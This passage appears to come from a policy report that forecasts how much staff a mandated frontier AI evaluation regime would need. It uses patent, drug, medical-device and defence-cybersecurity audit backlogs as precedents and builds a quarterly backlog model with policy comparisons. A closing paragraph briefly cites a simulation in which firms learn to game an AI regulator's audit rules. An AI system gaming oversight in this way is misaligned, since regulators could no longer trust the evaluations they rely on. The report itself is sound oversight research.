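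Notified bodies also had to forecast their workload after the extension, and in this case the law stayed the same long enough to test those forecasts. They knew how many certificates would expire and when, but they underestimated how long manufacturers would wait to send their files, so they received fewer than they had planned for.

### Drug review workloads

The FDA forecasts its workload every year to decide whether to raise its fees. Managers have usually overridden the formula's result, so we can learn little from the fees about how accurate the forecasts are. A fee that turns out too low could result from a bad forecast or from managers ignoring a good one.

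The FDA's headline figures can't be used to test its forecast fairly, because the predicted and actual numbers cover different work. The 127 original applications it forecast for fiscal 2026 are for its main drug centre alone, while the 157 it counted in fiscal 2025 include those at a second review centre. Comparing them would make the forecast look worse than it may have been.

Errors in forecasting the number of applications may not matter much. By the earlier calculation, twelve unexpected applications for novel drugs would add only about 1% to the staff that the fee programme needs. The agency's hiring plans were much less accurate, as it filled fewer than half of the new fee-funded positions it had planned for 2025. An outside reviewer should therefore check staffing forecasts as well as workload forecasts.

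### Cybersecurity audits of US defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a more recent case, and it resembles an AI mandate in that private assessors had to build a new industry before a legal deadline. It checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that Level 2 has 110 security requirements. Companies that handle defence-related information at this level must pass an assessment by an accredited private organisation every three years.

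A first phase, based on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The phase requiring outside assessors was due on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. According to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed both the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors, saying there were too few to do all the work by November. The self-assessments continue. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

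Davies based the case on a ratio of more than 100,000 companies to roughly 100 assessors. "The math just simply doesn't math", Davies told reporters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). Others had made similar forecasts. CyberSheath, which helps contractors comply, counted 118,000 companies and 83 assessor organisations, and calculated that each organisation would have to complete about 118 assessments a month. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors.

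This ratio compares companies with authorised organisations, not with individual assessors. GAO reported that in December 2025 there were 92 authorised organisations and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead an assessment. Another 28 organisations were waiting for a government assessment or for final authorisation. PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* (2026) reports that the number of authorised organisations had reached 103 by April.

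The ratio is also calculated as if every company needed an assessment at once. Under the department's 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024), companies would have needed certificates as they competed for new contracts, over several years. The department expected outside assessors to examine 135 medium and large companies in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. These figures leave out small companies, which make up about three-quarters of the contractors that handle such information.

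The department chose this schedule partly to match how fast it thought the supply of assessors could grow. That is a sensible way to introduce a mandate, but when planners set demand to fit the expected supply, their forecast can't show a shortage unless they also test slower supply growth. GAO found that the department had not worked out what it would do if private assessors couldn't meet its needs.

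Nobody knew the total demand very well either. A 2025 rule in the Federal Register (2025) estimated that all levels of the scheme together would affect 337,968 companies. The department reached this number in three steps:

1. It counted 28,164 companies that win relevant contracts in an average year, after removing an assumed number that sell only off-the-shelf products.
2. It doubled this to 56,328, on the assumption that two companies bid for each contract.
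3. It assumed five subcontractors for each bidder, which multiplies the total by six.

The department does not track losing bidders or subcontractors. The estimate assumes five subcontractors per bidder, and with three it would fall by a third, to about 225,000. One supplier can also appear in many bids, so the method probably counts some companies several times. The five-subcontractor estimate is about 50% higher than the 220,000 companies that the 2024 rule gave for the whole defence sector.

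The early results don't look like a shortage. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) counted 1,113 Level 2 certificates by the end of March and projected about 2,600 by the end of 2026, a year earlier than the department had forecast. Many of the certified companies had sought certificates before any contract required one. Summit 7 also put capacity at 395 assessments a month in May, well above demand, and called the shortage a "fictitious scenario". Summit 7 and CyberSheath both sell compliance services, but they reached opposite conclusions.

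ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* found even more unused capacity. It counted 125 certificates in February against a capacity of 1,496, or 8%. That capacity is nearly four times Summit 7's figure, possibly because the companies counted different assessors. Summit 7 assumed that half the qualified pool would do two assessments a month each, which implies a pool of about 395 people, closer to the 290 lead assessors than to the 633 certified ones. ISI Defense's figure would need about 750 people working at the same rate. If every assessment needs a lead, Summit 7's lower estimate is the better one.

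The optimists and pessimists were partly answering different questions. Assessing 118,000 companies once would take about 25 years at 395 assessments a month, and more than six years at 1,496 a month. Both are longer than the three years a certificate lasts. If the estimate of 118,000 is even roughly right, the industry had enough assessors for 2026 but far too few for the full programme. Whether a backlog would have formed in between depends on how fast new assessors qualified and how fast contracts began to require certificates.

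It would also have depended on when contractors were ready. ISI Defense says many aren't ready, and that assessors spend time on advice and practice assessments instead. CyberSheath reported that assessors were booking six to nine months ahead, which is hard to reconcile with so much unused capacity. Some contractors may have booked late dates to give themselves time to prepare, and the best-known assessors may have been full while others had gaps. An AI regulator that looked only at booking times could mistake either situation for a general shortage.

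Pentagon officials told GAO that they could manage a shortage by waiving the requirement. Summit 7 accepts this as a plan, but GAO objects that waivers wouldn't fix the shortage and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. Some subcontractors might also be unable to get a waiver. GAO has the better argument, because a waiver lets a contractor keep working without anyone checking its security. The EU Code of Practice has the same weakness, because it lets developers release models without outside evaluation when no evaluator is available.

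The suspension came four months before the deadline, so the forecast of a shortage can never be cleanly tested. The same happened with medical devices, and lawmakers also postponed the EU's high-risk AI duties. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that lawmakers will postpone a mandate, and give separate backlog forecasts for the original date and a later one.

### Forecasts and outcomes

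| Forecast | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| USPTO, 2007: over 1.3 million unexamined applications by the end of fiscal 2011 | 669,625 | Filings or output per examiner; hiring errors went the other way |
| USPTO, 2010: just over 530,000 by the end of fiscal 2012 | About 608,000 | Unclear; 800 fewer examiners than planned would be enough to explain it |
| USPTO, before 2020–21: a marked fall in filings | A smaller and shorter fall | Demand, made worse by rising attrition |
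| USPTO, 2024: a peak of 820,200 in fiscal 2026 | 837,928 in January 2025, then about 756,000 by August 2026 | Timing; later policies raised output |
| Notified bodies and industry, by 2022: too little capacity before May 2024 | The EU moved the deadline | No clean test; a shortfall was likely |
| Notified bodies, after the 2023 extension: more files than they received | Spare capacity and some layoffs | Manufacturers delayed their files |
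| FDA, 2025: 44 new fee-funded positions filled | 17 filled | Federal hiring freeze |
| US defence department, 2024: about 2,600 Level 2 certificates by the end of 2027 | On course for the end of 2026 before the suspension | Companies sought certificates early |
| US defence department and others, 2025–26: too few assessors for November 2026 | The department suspended the requirement | No clean test; the ratio treated all companies as due at once |

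## A worked forecast for a frontier AI mandate

A forecaster can combine workload, hiring and training in a spreadsheet with one row per quarter. Each row takes five steps:

1. usable staff = trained staff − (teaching share × trainees)
2. capacity = usable staff / work per evaluation
3. completed = the smallest of capacity, the access limit, and old backlog + new cases
4. new backlog = old backlog + new cases − completed
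5. next quarter's trained staff = trained staff + trainees who finish − trained staff who leave; next quarter's trainees = trainees + recruits − trainees who finish − trainees who leave

The teaching share is the fraction of a trained evaluator's time that one trainee takes up. The access limit is the maximum number of evaluations per quarter that developers' usage caps, data and computing allow, regardless of staffing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that the debate over access to models has overlooked how much data and computing auditors need, so this limit is hard to estimate.

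For the earlier example of 60 evaluators and 40 recruits, the first four steps give 50 usable staff, 12.5 completed evaluations and a backlog of 7.5 in the first quarter. The backlog peaks at 30 after a year and clears after 10 quarters.

The table compares the example's inputs with a range for frontier AI from the earlier estimates of workload and staff.

| Input | 60-evaluator example (all assumed) | Range for frontier AI | Basis of the range |
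|---|---|---|---|
| New work | 20 evaluations a quarter (80 person-years a year) | 32–220 person-years a year | Assumed numbers of companies and audits, checked against measured launches |
| Work per evaluation | 4 person-quarters | 4–8 for a level 1 audit, 13–27 for level 2 | Assumed, from expert estimates of cost |
| Trained staff | 60 | Equivalent of 15–65 full-time | Measured headcounts; assumes half their time goes on evaluations |
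| Recruits | 40 on the first day | Two for every three trained staff | Assumed |
| Training time | 4 quarters | 4 quarters | Borrowed from EU device assessors, who take 12–18 months |
| Teaching share | 0.25 | 0.25 | Assumed |
| Yearly attrition | None | 0–20% | 7.6% borrowed from the US patent office; 20% assumed |
| Access limit | None | Unknown | – |

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing each input in the example by 25%, one at a time, first in the helpful direction and then in the harmful one. With no changes, the backlog peaks at 30 and clears in quarter 10.

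| Input | Helpful change: peak backlog | Clears in quarter | Harmful change: peak backlog | Clears in quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 10 | 5 | 50 | Never |
| Work per evaluation | 13 | 5 | 40 | Never |
| Trained staff at the start | 15 | 6 | 45 | 40 |
| Training time | 23 | 8 | 38 | 13 |
| Recruits | 33 | 9 | 28 | 15 |
| Teaching share | 28 | 10 | 33 | 11 |

The number of cases and the work per evaluation matter most because the body has little spare capacity once training ends. It can then finish 25 evaluations a quarter and receives 20. If either rose by 25%, the spare capacity would disappear and the backlog would stay at its first-year level. The teaching share affects only the first year. A regulator that could measure only one thing before a mandate should measure staff hours per evaluation, since it can at least count launches from public announcements.

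Hiring more recruits raises the backlog's peak, because they need more teaching, but clears the backlog sooner. A manager who aimed for the lowest peak would therefore hire too few people.

Larger changes can stop the backlog from clearing at all:

| Change to the example | Backlog after one year | Clears in quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 |
| Automation cuts work per evaluation by a quarter | 13 | 5 |
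| 40 existing models fall due on the first day | 70 | 18 |
| 7.6% yearly attrition, every leaver replaced | 32 | 17 |
| 20% yearly attrition, every leaver replaced | 36 | Never |
| 20% yearly attrition, nobody replaced | 34 | Never |
| New cases grow by 22% a year | 36 | Never |
| Work per evaluation doubles | 55 | Never |
| Access limit of 15 evaluations a quarter | 30 | Never |

If work per evaluation doubles, the body needs 160 trained evaluators to keep pace but has only 100 after training. With the access limit, it has enough evaluators, but 40 are idle.

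At an attrition rate of 20% a year, 5.4% of trained staff and trainees leave each quarter. If the body replaces everyone who leaves, it keeps 100 employees, but from the second year 20 of them are always in training, and teaching them takes up the time of five others. The remaining 75 can finish 18.75 evaluations a quarter, fewer than the 20 that arrive. A body of this size falls behind at any attrition rate above 16%. At 20%, it would need about 107 employees to keep pace, and about 133 to finish the 25 evaluations a quarter that 100 could finish if nobody left.

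The growth rate of 22% comes from Kumar and Manning's medians for new models above the EU's compute threshold between 2026 and 2028. At that rate, new cases exceed 25 a quarter by quarter 6, and the backlog falls in only one quarter before it starts growing again. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a formula for how long a one-off increase in capacity lasts when demand compounds:

extra years = ln(new capacity / old capacity) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

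Doubling capacity delays a backlog by about 3.5 years if cases grow 22% a year, and by 6.6 years if they grow 11%. Slowing the growth in cases, for example by exempting more updates, can help as much as a large round of hiring. But Kumar and Manning expect percentage growth to decline over time, so the formula may be too pessimistic beyond the first few years.

The automation case assumes that automation reduces the total human time each evaluation takes. Bartolucci and Vivo's *Queue & AI* implies that AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking its output and fixing its mistakes take less human time than doing the work by hand. If automation cut each evaluation from four person-quarters to three, but one in three evaluations then had to be completely repeated, the average would return to four person-quarters.

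These results all use average arrivals. If AI models arrive at random at the same average rate, there is a 90% chance that the backlog after the first year would be between about 15 and 45. A regulator that planned for 30 and saw 42 would have no reason yet to think the forecasting model was wrong.

### A range for frontier AI

AI audits vary in length, so new work and backlog are easier to count in staff time. Workloads of 32 and 220 person-years a year need 32 and 220 full-time staff, respectively. The middle case assumes 10 companies and roughly 100 person-years of work, from 35 level 1 audits at 1.5 person-years each and 10 level 2 audits at five each. The low staffing figure excludes the UK's AI Security Institute.

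In every case below, recruits start with the mandate, nobody leaves, access is unlimited and developers wait for evaluation.

| New work, person-years a year | Trained staff at the start | Share of first year's work finished | Capacity as a share of new work in the second year | Wait for a new case after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 65 | 100% | Over 100% | No lasting backlog |
| 32 | 15 | 39% | 78% | 13 months |
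| 100 | 40 | 33% | 67% | 18 months |
| 220 | 65 | 25% | 49% | 31 months |
| 220 | 15 | 6% | 11% | 16 years |

Lawmakers would change the rules long before the wait reached 16 years, but a backlog forms in every case except the one that combines the smallest workload with the largest staff. On these assumptions, a frontier mandate that started today without advance hiring would probably leave more than half of its first year's work unfinished. The British institute accounts for nearly all the difference between 15 and 65 staff, so an agreement to share its work could help as much as a large hiring programme.

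The staff figures are probably too low because several evaluators publish no headcount. The workload estimate could also be too low. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 how much staff time each part of an AI audit would need within one to three years if the risks remained high. They allowed for 10 to 100 people working for a month on each of four kinds of test: expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, measurement of dangerous capabilities, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its effects on society. Adding the smaller tests, interpretation and management brings the total for model testing alone to about 4 to 36 person-years per model.

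That total exaggerates the uncertainty, because the parts are unlikely to all reach their lowest or highest values at once. A level 1 audit might also leave out the studies of users and society. Without them, the range is still about 2 to 19 person-years, compared with the one to two assumed here. If 60 models a year each took 19 person-years, the annual workload would be over 1,100 person-years, five times the high case.

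Stein and colleagues also scaled the staff of other American regulators to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. This gave 100 to 200 people at the medical device regulator's rate and 600 to 900 at the aviation regulator's. The high case of 220 people is therefore not extreme compared with other industries, though Stein and colleagues acknowledge that an industry's size may not match its demand for audits.

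To keep utilisation at 80%, the low case needs 40 full-time evaluators and the high case 275. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per technical employee, they would cost $14 million and $96 million a year. Training time may be harder to find than money. With a teaching share of 0.25, one trained evaluator teaching full-time can teach four recruits. If half the trained evaluators teach instead of testing models, and nobody leaves, the number of trained people triples each year. A country starting with 15 would have 45 after one year, which is enough for the low case, but would need three years to pass 275.

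### Comparing policies

The next comparison uses the 60-evaluator example again and applies one policy at a time. Delay is measured in model-quarters, so one model waiting for a year counts as four. The figures leave out the short waits that random arrivals cause.

| Policy | Peak backlog | Clears in quarter | Total delay, model-quarters | Models that miss evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits start with the mandate | 30 | 10 | 150 | 0 |
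| Recruits start a year earlier | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| A fifth of the first year's models fall due a year later | 14 | 10 | 86, plus 64 built into the deadlines | 0 |
| Minor updates, half of all cases, get half the usual work | 13 | 5 | 33 | 0 |
| Release by default at the end of the quarter | 0 | – | 0 | 30 |

Hiring a year earlier gives the best result but adds about $14 million in salaries, some of which would be wasted if lawmakers postponed the mandate. Borrowing 30 experienced evaluators for the first year would also prevent the backlog. IFP suggests using staff from other agencies as a stopgap, and Stein and colleagues suggest a standing pool of accredited experts from universities and companies. Borrowing adds no capacity overall if those people would otherwise be evaluating models elsewhere.

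Staggered deadlines halve the backlog's peak but don't clear it sooner, because the evaluators are busy throughout and have the same total work to do. The total delay also stays at 150 model-quarters, 64 of which the law now schedules. However, staggering lets lawmakers choose which models wait. They could let the least capable models go on sale and have them evaluated a year later, while riskier models wait less.

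This matters more when existing models also need evaluation. If 40 existing models are due on the first day, the backlog reaches 70 after a year, and a new model submitted at that point waits more than eight months. If five are due each quarter from the start of the second year instead, the backlog peaks at 30 and the same new model waits less than four months. Under both schedules, evaluators finish the last case in quarter 18.

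Lighter evaluation for minor updates reduces the work itself. It could plausibly apply to half of launches, since roughly half of Anthropic's recent launches were cheaper companions to a stronger model. Some updates will turn out to need a full evaluation after the light one. If one in five does, the peak backlog rises to about 21 and clears in quarter 7, which is still much better than evaluating everything in full. The larger risk is that a light evaluation clears an update that should have had a full one. Developers would also have a reason to describe new models as updates, so the evaluators should decide which models count as updates.

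Under release by default, the backlog of 30 becomes 30 released models that nobody outside the company has tested. From the second year, the body can evaluate five more models a quarter than it receives. If the law requires it to go back to the missed models, it can finish them by quarter 10, the same quarter the backlog would have cleared if developers had waited. Both rules then produce 200 evaluations in ten quarters, but requiring developers to wait delays the models, while release by default exposes people to untested ones in the meantime.

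Random arrivals would cause a few more misses under this rule. Even if the body could evaluate 25 models a quarter and an average of 20 arrived, more than 25 would fall due in about one of every nine quarters. The body would miss, on average, about one model every three quarters.

### Other simulations of review capacity

Several published simulations cover parts of this problem, but none of those below combines an AI evaluation queue with the hiring and training of evaluators. The USPTO's Patent Pendency Model is the closest in structure. It reports waiting times both with and without restarting the clock when an applicant pays for another round of examination. An AI forecast needs both measures, because restarting the clock for each repeat evaluation would hide much of a developer's wait.

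The quarterly calculation fixes hiring in advance, but in practice managers adjust staffing in response to the backlog. Rust, Saeed and colleagues include that response in *Re-designing policy and process in health care service delivery*, which simulates disability examinations at an American veterans' hospital. The hospital had few examiners of its own and borrowed most of the rest from other departments and outside contractors as demand changed. An AI evaluation body whose recruits need a year of training can't respond as quickly. If the 60-evaluator body waited until its backlog reached 10 before hiring the 40 recruits, it would hire them two quarters late. The backlog would peak at 40 and clear in quarter 14, a year later than with hiring planned in advance.

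Rust and colleagues also vary output by type of worker. In a one-hour appointment, a specialist completed 0.63 of a patient's assessment and a physician's assistant completed 0.87, because assistants could do more types of examination. The simulation, like the quarterly calculation, tracks totals instead of individual cases and leaves out random variation. Its starting figures may be inconsistent or may cover different things. By Little's law, 2,543 waiting patients and 153 referrals a week imply a wait of about 17 weeks, but the hospital reported an average of 37.8 days.

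The quarterly calculation also puts every case in one queue, so it can badly underestimate the effect of a small reform. In *Improving Patent Examination Efficiency and Quality*, Sharon and Liu (2007) modelled patent examiners who take some kinds of case before others. The USPTO wanted to limit repeat filings, which took up 30% of examiners' time, but the limit would affect only a fifth of those filings, or 6% of the work. Sharon and Liu argued that the effect could still be large, because low-priority cases get only the time left over. Suppose AI evaluators spend 80% of their time on incidents and repeat evaluations, which always go first. Cutting that to 74% raises the share left for new models from 20% to 26%, which is 30% more time. Sharon and Liu had little public data and made strong assumptions, so their work is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular forecast.

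Other simulators track which reviewers can take which cases, as *QUEST* (2021) does for people who review online content. For example, its users can add 200 hours of made-up jobs to test whether reviewers in Texas could take on another queue. A version for AI would need a list of which teams have the contracts, clearances and skills to evaluate each developer's models. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulates a simpler queue, in which one or two identical auditors take cases in order of arrival.

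Simulations of AI oversight mostly hold the number of auditors fixed or leave it out. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmark scores influence developers, customers and funders. One evaluator scores all six developers in every round, so no queue can form. In one version of the simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), the regulator can increase or decrease audits without hiring or training anyone, while firms learn to game its rules. The quarterly calculation accounts for the supply of auditors, but its developers never change their behaviour in response to the rules.

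*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) limits its simulated auditor to one case per turn. The limit reduced the share of cases reviewed from 100% to 65.6%, but the auditor caught bias in over 80% of the cases it reviewed, with or without the limit. Reviewing the riskiest cases first recovered much of the lost coverage, though the improvement in bias caught was not statistically significant. Quality probably held steady because the limit didn't shorten the time for each case. Patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, so a forecast for human evaluators should allow for quality falling as the backlog grows.
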